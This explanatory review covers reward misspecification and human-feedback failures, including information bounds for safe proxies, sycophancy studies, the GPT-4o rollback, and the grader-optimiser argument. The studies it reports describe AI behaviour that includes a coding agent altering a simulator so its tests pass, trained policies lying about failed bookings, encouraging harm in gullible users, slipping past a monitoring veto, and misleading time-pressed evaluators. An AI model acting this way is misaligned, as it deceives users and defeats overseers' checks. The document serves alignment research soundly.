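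Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. The second is a policy that optimises an uninformed reward function. A superintelligent robot with an untrained network as its reward function would do everything in its power to produce whatever camera images the network scores highly, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours.

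Marklund and colleagues also describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward is higher when there are fewer outages and when the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then modifies the simulator so the code keeps passing the tests. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but they argue that there are far too many possible tricks to forbid in advance.

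Theorem 1 turns this into a minimum amount of information. It uses a quantity called attainability, the probability that an agent who knew the environment and wanted one particular outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments that might turn out to be real. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome and t the safety threshold. Let ε be the average true reward from maximising an uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation. If the agent's expected true reward is to reach t, then

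bits of information about true preferences in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D,

where D = t log₂(t/ε) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − ε)).

D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability t and one with probability ε.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose all outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and the environment will make only one group reachable. In each group, 1% of the outcomes are safe. The designer doesn't know which group will be reachable, so the proxy has to be informative about all of them. Raising the chance of a safe top-scoring outcome from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits per group. A million groups therefore take at least 2.3 million bits, nearly all of which the agent will never use.

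### Is the required amount prohibitive?

Marklund and colleagues conclude that a safe proxy would need a prohibitive amount of information. But with an attainability of one in a million, a threshold of 0.5 and an ε of 0.01, their bound is about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes, which is the length of a short novel.

| Attainability (p) | Minimum size, ε = 0.01 | Minimum size, ε = 0.000001 |
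|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 291 kB | 1.1 MB |
| One in a billion | 291 MB | 1.1 GB |
| One in a trillion | 291 GB | 1.1 TB |
| One in a quadrillion | 291 TB | 1,100 TB |

A label that marks one of two answers as better carries at most one bit, so getting 2.3 million bits from comparisons alone would take at least 2.3 million of them, nearly eight times as many as in the largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues. But the bound counts information from every source, including written principles and the enormous amount of human text on which language models train. The proxy's size also limits how much information it can hold. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, can hold at most 140 gigabytes. With ε at 0.01, such a model falls short of the bound once attainability drops below about one in 480 billion.

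The theorem gives only a minimum, so 300 kilobytes might not be enough. Still, the conclusion that the amount needed is prohibitive depends on far more extreme values. Marklund and colleagues suggest such values for their coding agent, where an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes. Any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would have to specify perhaps millions or billions of them, which adds up to millions or billions of terabytes.

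The figure of terabytes per outcome is the weaker part of this estimate, because D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and the length of the record doesn't matter in itself. If one record in ten is safe, it takes about 3.3 bits to single out a safe one, however long the records are. For D to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, ε would have to be about 1/2^(16 trillion).

Safe records might be that rare among all possible strings of data, because nearly all strings are gibberish. But ε also includes half the standard deviation of the true reward. If true reward, on a scale from −1 to 1, has a standard deviation of just 0.02 across the worlds that an agent with an arbitrary goal might produce, then ε is at least 0.01 and D is at most 2.3 bits. For D to reach a terabyte, people would have to be indifferent between ruined worlds to trillions of decimal places. The true requirement could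 still be much higher than the bound, but Theorem 1 would not prove it.

Extremely low attainability is much easier to justify, at least for exact records. Forty unpredictable yes-or-no events that the agent can't influence, such as whether a given customer calls on a given day, are enough to make the attainability of any exact record less than one in a trillion. A grid's logs contain far more than forty such events. Taken literally, Theorem 1 therefore gives an astronomical bound, and the argument depends mainly on its assumption about how the rewards of different records are related.

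### Testing the assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so an agent that learned one blackout was terrible would learn nothing about how bad another was, even if the two differed only by a single customer's phone call. No learned reward model works like this. Reward models are useful because preferences about one case carry over to similar ones.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption. It groups outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between cells. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now means the chance of reaching any outcome in a cell. If the forty events don't matter to anyone, all the records that differ only in those events belong in one cell, which may be easy to reach. If that cell's attainability is near 1, the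 bound shrinks to a few bits.

They argue that cells won't help much in practice, because similar outcomes in a deterministic environment should be about equally attainable. If every outcome in a cell is attainable whenever any of them is, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome. If a single outcome's attainability is one in a billion, the cell's is too.

This fails for any detail that the agent doesn't control. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely weather patterns for next week. The record "the grid stayed on through pattern 417" is attainable only if pattern 417 occurs, so its attainability is at most one in a thousand. A competent agent might keep the grid on in all thousand patterns, which would give the cell "the grid stayed on" an attainability of 1. The outcomes in this cell are very similar, but only one of them is attainable at a time.

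Under Theorem 2, the bound remains astronomical only if there are a huge number of kinds of outcome, each reachable only in rare circumstances and each with a value that can't be inferred from the others. A superintelligent agent might conceivably face such a choice among technologies and strategies that no human has imagined. But even then, a broad preference, such as that people should stay alive, would apply to a great many of them. Real preferences generalise to a degree somewhere between perfectly, as the theorem has them do within a cell, and not at all, as it has them do between cells. Marklund and colleagues leave that intermediate case to future work. So far, the theorem shows how a fixed proxy could need too much information, but doesn't establish that it does.

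The second assumption is that the agent is an exact maximiser, which knows its environment completely and finds the best of all possible policies. No optimiser in Gao's experiments came close to this, even with 60,000 samples per question. Theorems 1 and 2 don't cover weaker optimisers, and another theorem in the paper shows that a sufficiently restrained agent can beat the uninformed baseline using a proxy with very little information. Developers also usually stop training and deploy the system with its weights frozen. Marklund and colleagues note that such a system doesn't explicitly optimise an objective in use, but they leave open whether it might behave as if it did.

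The assumption that the designer fixes the proxy in advance may matter most, because it produces the entire factor of 1/p. In the example with a million groups, a designer who could wait until the agent found out which group was reachable would need 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. Marklund and colleagues accept that learning preferences during deployment should reduce this requirement. Ordinary RLHF already does a little of this, since people usually compare answers that a model has actually produced. The theorem is better evidence against fixing a reward once and for all than against rewards based on human judgement in general.

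### What should count as a catastrophe?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy later identified a weakness in their theorem's definition of catastrophe. The definition depends on what a very capable agent with an unrelated goal would do, which isn't obvious and is part of what people disagree about. Their later paper replaces both reference points.

The upper one becomes the baseline value, which is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. An agent that does worse than this has done harm, but a robot that knocks over a vase has also done harm, so the definition needs a scale. The lower reference point, the orthogonal value, is the value of a future that has nothing to do with human preferences. To make this precise, Marklund and colleagues take the probability distribution over futures that the shortest computer program can describe, chosen independently of what people want. Performance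 V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

They illustrate the idea with Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. A player has spent a long time building a city and is considering whether to bring in an AI helper. Very short programs can describe a world of random blocks or a world of empty air, and neither contains a city. Falling to the orthogonal value therefore means losing everything the player has built, but this is still much better than the worst case. If the player has a phobia of spiders, a malicious helper could build a city in which every structure looks like a giant spider. A short program is very unlikely to produce such a city by accident.

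A smaller example uses a 48-by-48 grid with one spot that people want to be near and one they want to avoid. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 7.0 is about 0.1-catastrophic and one that achieves 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. Unlike pairwise comparisons, this scale provides a natural minimum for the claim that quality stays acceptable under any pressure, which is that the agent should leave people no worse off than they would be without it.

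Theorem 1 still holds at its lower end after the change. When rewards are independent across outcomes and unrelated to what is attainable, any outcome chosen without regard to human preferences has the average true reward, whether a short program or a powerful optimiser with an arbitrary goal chose it.

How each model treats that average outcome also explains why two similar models lead to such different conclusions. Aouad and colleagues note that their set-up is close to the one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Both have independent rewards, options that are only sometimes available and preference data collected in advance. If only one answer in a million suits a given question, then by Aouad and colleagues' formula, 10,000 comparisons can improve on an average answer by at most 0.2 standard deviations. A policy with too little data therefore ends up close to average.

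For Aouad's team, an average result is only disappointing, because best-of-n chooses among drafts from an existing model. Most of those drafts are harmless, and an average one is what the starting policy already gives. Marklund's team considers an extremely capable agent, which chooses from a much wider range of outcomes. They see an average result as catastrophic, because the average outcome within such an agent's reach is a world without the things people have built. If the agent can rearrange a power grid, for example, the average outcome may leave people without electricity.

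## What happens when the judge is a real person?

Human raters introduce the judgement gap, because a policy can learn to exploit their mistakes. The best-known example is sycophancy, telling people what they like to hear instead of what is true or useful.

### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, in the case of Llama 2. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to have written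 it.

None of this proves that raters were responsible, so Sharma's team examined human raters' choices between 15,000 pairs of answers, from a dataset Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The team then estimated how much each feature changed the odds that a rater would choose an answer. These features alone predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

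Agreement with the user was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer won, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

Optimisation can greatly amplify a small preference among raters. Suppose two answers differ only in that one agrees with the user, and raters choose the agreeable one 56% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. At τ = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by 11, so a policy that agreed half the time before training agrees 92% of the time afterwards.

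This calculation leaves out the reward for truthfulness, which works against agreement whenever the user is mistaken. When Sharma's team optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also built a variant by adding text in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Best-of-n selection with this variant gave more truthful answers than with the original. The reward model could therefore distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores indicated.

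The assistants in that study are long out of date, but later work supports part of the explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, seldom dropped an answer when the user objected. Every checkpoint with further training did so at least sometimes. If the objection named an alternative answer, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

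That further training includes both imitating example replies and optimising for human preferences, so the result doesn't isolate raters' comparisons as the cause. Yao and colleagues found a second sycophantic behaviour with a different origin, which may explain why earlier researchers had found sycophancy in models with no preference training.

Measuring sycophancy is harder than these percentages suggest. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds across 948 situations that put a model under social pressure. A classifier that read only the replies could tell the kinds apart just 57.8% of the time, although they were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. An overall sycophancy score could therefore fall even as one kind increased. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five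 ways researchers measure sycophancy and criticised the research for not evaluating how people perceive it. Some replies that count as sycophantic in a test may strike users as merely polite.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said its developers had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the updated model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

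The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. OpenAI considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable replies when they give these marks. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

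A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.2. At 30%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2, and a strongly optimised policy switches from one to the other. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights.)

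The results of OpenAI's pre-release tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests also seemed to like it. Such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they measured much the same thing as the new reward and were unlikely to expose its faults.

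Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even if A/B tests look good. It also planned to offer volunteers an early trial and to give hands-on testing more weight. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to users'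 long-term satisfaction.

The episode shows that immediate approval and considered judgement can diverge in a product with 500 million weekly users. It isn't a clean experiment on human feedback, because OpenAI gave no figures for how much the thumbs signal contributed. The company could correct the fault quickly because flattery is easy to see once people look for it.

### Users who can be influenced

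A few months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had studied how far training on user feedback might change a model's behaviour. Using real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so language models played the users. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had behaved well in almost all the test situations beforehand.

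In one situation, a user wants to book a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to rate the assistant badly for mentioning it. The policy learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another, users tell a chatbot therapist that they are tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and they reward encouragement, which the policy learned to give. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

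At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues then limited this to a minority whose background details suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users could be influenced, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and treat everyone else properly.

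A policy that can tell users apart doesn't have to trade one group's approval against the other's. Suppose 98% of users reward sound advice and a susceptible 2% reward encouragement, with each user giving 1 point for the kind of reply they reward and 0 for the other. Sound advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98, encouragement for everyone earns 0.02, and giving each group the kind it rewards earns 1. This targeted policy scores highest however small the minority is, although a smaller minority gives training fewer examples to learn from. The policy needs some cue that distinguishes the two groups, but the cue needn't mention gullibility, and the effect persisted when Williams's team left that out.

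They tried two main remedies. One was to mix examples from standard safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though they improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the harmful policy scored no worse on them than the original model.

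The other remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini checked the conversations and removed those it considered harmful before the policy trained on them. This often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere. In the booking task, it stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy task, the policy trained only on borderline conversations that had passed the check, yet it still learned to produce plainly harmful ones.

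The experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. More generally, Williams's team point out that a policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can only exploit weaknesses that raters share. Users, by contrast, reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation.

### Wrong answers that look right

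Paid raters share several weaknesses, including a lack of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers harder for time-pressed raters to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

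For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Wen's team had dismissed other recruits for carelessness, cheating or blind agreement with the model, and paid more for correct verdicts. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

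The team trained the reading model against two rewards. The general one came from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, and the task-specific one came from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The programming reward was modelled on how evaluators had checked programs in a pilot study. They had used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

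| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely did. In the task-specific case, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed a coin.

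The evaluators tried at least as hard after the models were trained as before. On the reading task they still used the full three minutes, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. On the programming task, the trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. One program passed all the tests that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

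Wen's team also trained models with rewards based on the true answers. Correctness improved, and evaluators accepted wrong answers much less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem and that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make a model misleading.

### A dispute over the set-up

Those rewards may have been much worse than the ones developers use. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading-comprehension model was given only the first 482 tokens of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged that this was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models were given none of the passage. A model can't learn to answer correctly without the text it needs, and a reward model without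 the passage can only reward arguments that sound right. After training, the reading-comprehension model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

In the version with the general reward, Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both models. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward.

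Wen's team defended the limits on information as realistic, and their first author pointed out that the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full text either. The critics reply, in their article on ICLR Blogposts, that those judges had other aids and that Wen's paper never mentions the choice to limit information. The critics have the stronger argument because, although raters often know too little, a developer who wanted correct answers would not hide nine-tenths of the text from the model.

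Their further claim, that reward hacking disappeared even when they put the cuts back, is weaker because they define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy. In that run, the reward rose while accuracy stayed close to chance, which still resembles Wen's original finding that approval rose without much gain in correctness.

The critics also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. If evaluators still accepted 70% of them, about 20% of all answers would be both wrong and accepted, since 28% of answers were wrong. The figure for Wen's untrained model is about 22%, assuming 52% accuracy and a 46.7% acceptance rate for wrong answers. In that case, training would have made each wrong answer more likely to be accepted without increasing the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted.

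The programming result is less affected. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna's team didn't retrain the programming model. Wen's experiment is good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to sound right, but it doesn't reliably show how often standard RLHF produces such a model.

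### How easily people change their minds

Newer systems are far more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter models in Wen's study. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

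The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence.

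The AI's advantage in debate seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A participant who spent a typical 14-minute conversation only checking those claims would have had about 23 seconds for each.

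Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. This is a serious problem for any reward based on how convincing people find an answer.

These participants' task differed from a rater's, though. They gave opinions on political questions that have no answer key, and nobody paid them to find errors. The researchers had told the AI to persuade, whereas in RLHF a model becomes persuasive only if training rewards it. A rater can also compare two answers side by side, and may notice mistakes in one by reading the other. The effects on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this matters less for training because raters' judgements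 are recorded immediately.

### Would better raters be enough?

Some evidence suggests that developers may only need to pay raters more, give them more time or hire experts. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had not revealed. The correct answers in Wen's reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers can answer such questions. Training on those answers also produced a much less misleading model than training on the imperfect rewards.

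Careful verdicts might not take more time in total. At three minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take 5,000 hours, which is also enough for 10,000 comparisons of half an hour each. In the earlier example of the data ceiling, using a tenth as many comparisons loses only 12% of the possible gain. This is a good trade if the longer look removes a systematic error.

Higher pay alone looks less promising. In Wen's reading task, an evaluator who used the full three minutes and was always right earned $60 an hour, yet the group's verdicts still got worse. More time doesn't help either if the reward model can't use the result. Wen's task-specific reward model was trained on verdicts from people with no time limit, but it wasn't given the passages. Training against that reward model produced the largest rise in wrong verdicts.

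There is little direct evidence about the effect of expertise. Wen's team didn't compare more and less skilled evaluators, which they list as a limitation. The programmers made fewer errors than the readers, but they had a different task and more time. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This comparison doesn't show how much knowledge protected people from persuasion in general.

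The benefit of a better rater also depends on how hard the task is for the policy. Suppose raters approve every right answer and a fixed share of wrong ones, and training keeps only the approved answers, in their original proportions. The table shows the percentage of approved answers that are wrong.

| Right answers before training | Rater accepts 40% of wrong answers | Rater accepts 5% of wrong answers |
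|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 5% |
| 10% | 78% | 31% |
| 1% | 98% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 98% |

The careful rater nearly solves the problem on questions that the policy gets right half the time, but on questions that it almost never gets right, most of the answers that even the careful rater approves are wrong. Wen's reading model, which had to answer without most of the story, was in a similar position. Better raters therefore help more where the policy can already find good answers than at the edge of its ability, where developers may most want to improve it. This is one reason researchers propose giving raters help from other AI systems.

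Even the most skilled raters will make some errors because they lack information. A user who can't see that the booking tool failed won't discover it by thinking longer, and advice that does harm a year later may look excellent today. One remedy is to show raters more of what happened, such as the tool's error log. The white lines in the robot-hand scene gave raters this kind of extra information. Another remedy is to wait for the results before rating.

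## Is the fault in the judge, or in building an agent that aims at the verdict?

Raters judge better when they are shown more or can wait for the results. In 2022, the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that no such improvement will be enough if an agent's only aim is a high evaluation. Such an agent will search for ways to fool its evaluator, and they expect a capable agent to find one. They advise against building this kind of agent.

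Their usual example is an AI whose designers want diamonds. One part of it, the actor, proposes plans. Another part, the grader, scores each plan by estimating how many diamonds it would produce. The grader can be a person, a reward model or a formula. The actor is a grader-optimiser if its main or only aim is to increase the grader's score.

### The argument step by step

1. A grader-optimiser picks the plan with the highest score it can find, whatever the reason for that score.
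2. It has an enormous number of plans to choose from.
3. Every grader that people know how to make, human or machine, scores some of those plans far too high.
4. The plan it picks will therefore probably be one that fools the grader. A better grader changes which plan that is, but the plan still won't produce the diamonds.

Step 1 is true by definition, and simple arithmetic supports step 2. An agent with ten options at each of thirty moments has 10³⁰ possible plans. Even if only one plan in 10²⁵ fools the grader, 100,000 plans do. If any of these scores higher than every honest plan, an agent that aims for the highest score will choose a plan that fools the grader, which is an extreme case of the optimiser's curse.

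The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is an unproven judgement. Turner and Baker are about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. They imagine a team of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would yield. Human minds have weaknesses, so some plan would impair the team's thinking and make them write down a huge number.

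The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers without looking at the plan. If he still didn't trust himself to judge it, he would return an error message. Turner answered that this works only if the whole procedure gives a sound score to every possible plan. Dai's method shows that a grader can protect itself by refusing to judge. But a grader that refuses too often is useless, and to refuse only suspicious plans it has to recognise every one of them.

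Capping the scores may not help much. If no plan can score above 1, some honest plans may tie with the deceptive ones for first place, and the result then depends on how many plans of each kind reach the top. A counting argument in the essay suggests that more of them would be shortcuts. Suppose a plan has thirty steps with ten options each, and an honest way of earning the top score requires ten particular steps while a trick requires five. The other steps can be filled in 10²⁰ ways for the honest plan and 10²⁵ ways for the trick, so an actor choosing at random among the top plans would pick the trick 100,000 times as often. This holds only if tricks are shorter than honest work and the remaining steps don't affect the score.

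### Two children

Turner and Baker illustrate the problem with a story about a boy who has been misbehaving at school. His mother can choose his motives. She can make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well. Turner and Baker call the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child.

At first they act alike, because evaluation-child plans his day by consulting a mental model of his mother, who approves of hard work. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and unknowingly gives slightly better ratings to plans that keep him near the gym, so he studies a little less and spends more time there. Later he understands his model of her well enough to find that if he covers an unused blackboard with strange symbols and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model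 returns a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Eventually he can devise an argument that would persuade her to give any score, and schoolwork no longer affects what he does.

Value-child has no reason to look for any of this. Scribbling on a blackboard wouldn't make him work harder, so the plan doesn't appeal to him, whatever his mother would think of it.

The story assumes that the mother can install either motive. When Dai asked how she would produce value-child, Turner said he didn't know how to do it perfectly, but that it must be possible because some people care about working hard.

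### What the argument doesn't cover

The argument is about what a trained agent is trying to do, not whether grades were used to train it. If designers reward a robot each time it touches a diamond, the rewards change how the robot makes decisions, but the robot needn't aim at rewards. So the argument applies to RLHF only if RLHF produces agents that aim at the grade.

The problem also doesn't require tampering with the grader's hardware, or even a grader that exists. An agent could aim at plans that Albert Einstein would rate highly after thinking for a while, and it would look for plans that would have fooled him. Evaluation-child likewise exploits the model of his mother in his own head, and doesn't need to interfere with her.

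People also grade plans without being grader-optimisers. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is just planning. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun. Turner makes the same contrast with two versions of a man called Bill. The first Bill is working out how to get back the diamonds that thieves have taken from him. The second Bill, who is a grader-optimiser, studies neuroscience because all he wants is to believe that he has diamonds.

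Turner also narrowed the claim after a correspondent pointed out that a grader could give 1 to a single exact plan, such as sitting on a chair and chewing gum in a particular way, and 0 to everything else. Nothing can fool that grader. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had raised a similar case earlier. Turner's revised claim is that nobody knows how to build an agent that searches all real-world plans for the top score and picks a plan that does what people want but that they couldn't have specified themselves. The exception therefore has little practical use, since people want capable AI largely for plans they couldn't have thought of.

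### Why diamonds are no easier than human values

Turner and Baker think the grader fails even when the goal is simple, whereas many arguments about AI safety start from the complexity of human values. Their examples include planting flowers, petting dogs, moving a single strawberry and playing noughts and crosses. In each case, they expect a superintelligent actor with a wide choice of real-world plans to beat the grader. They infer that the problem comes from the design, which adds a large, fixed amount of difficulty to any goal.

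This sets their argument apart from that of Marklund's team, which concerns how much information about human preferences a proxy must hold. For diamonds, that information might fit into a sentence. But the grader also has to predict what a plan will lead to, and a search through all plans favours those whose results the grader predicts wrongly. The robot hand that fooled its raters is a small example, since grasping an object is about as simple as goals get. That grader was easy to repair, though, so how hard it is to build a good enough grader also depends on how capable the actor is.

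David Manheim, who co-wrote the four-part classification of Goodhart effects, put grader-optimisation in the adversarial category. Turner thinks that wanting diamonds is entirely different from wanting a high estimate of diamonds, and that the Goodhart label hides this. He argues that a person fanatical about pink diamonds and another fanatical about white ones would both still produce diamonds if they were made superintelligent, but he expects that an AI aiming at evaluations of diamonds would not.

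### An agent that avoids its own mistakes

In two companion essays, Turner describes how an agent might pursue diamonds without aiming at a score. His account draws on shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope. In this theory, a value is a collection of learned influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain situations. A person who likes sweets might have one habit of reaching for any sweet in view, another of planning to get some when hungry, and thousands more. Someone who lost a few of these habits would still like sweets. Turner concludes that values don't need to be as precise as a grader does, because nothing inside the person searches for the input that would activate them most strongly.

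He sketches a program for such an agent:

1. Start with a plan to do nothing.
2. Think of five changes to the plan and predict what each would lead to.
3. Accept the first change that would produce more diamonds.
4. Repeat until no change helps, then carry out the plan.

The agent also applies this process to its own thinking. Suppose it considers simulating a malevolent superintelligence that would convince it the simulation was a wonderful way to make diamonds. The agent can predict that being tricked would produce few diamonds, so it works on its manufacturing methods instead. A grader-optimiser would choose to be tricked, because that would raise the score.

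This safeguard works only if the agent can spot a dangerous line of thought before following it. A commenter called tailcalled described a value-child who reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and dies when a friend operates on him. Turner accepted that this could happen, but argued that value-child makes such mistakes by accident, whereas evaluation-child deliberately looks for mistakes in the grader.

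### Does the argument reach only crude graders?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change and can't mark a plan down for seeming sketchy. He also thought Turner's alternative still contained a hidden conflict between actor and grader. For example, a programmer who wants diamonds may build an AI with a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. The AI then finds what it considers a brilliant way to make diamonds, but the programmer thinks it is exploiting a loophole.

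After the two had talked, Turner blamed the disagreement on his own unclear writing. In December 2022 he clarified that grader-optimisation doesn't cover every optimisation that includes a grader. Byrnes later explained the distinction by saying it is almost a tautology that people do what feels like a good idea to them, but only a hedonist sets out to have thoughts that feel good. Turner said he found nothing in this to disagree with. They agreed on what the term means, but this doesn't answer Byrnes's point about the programmer.

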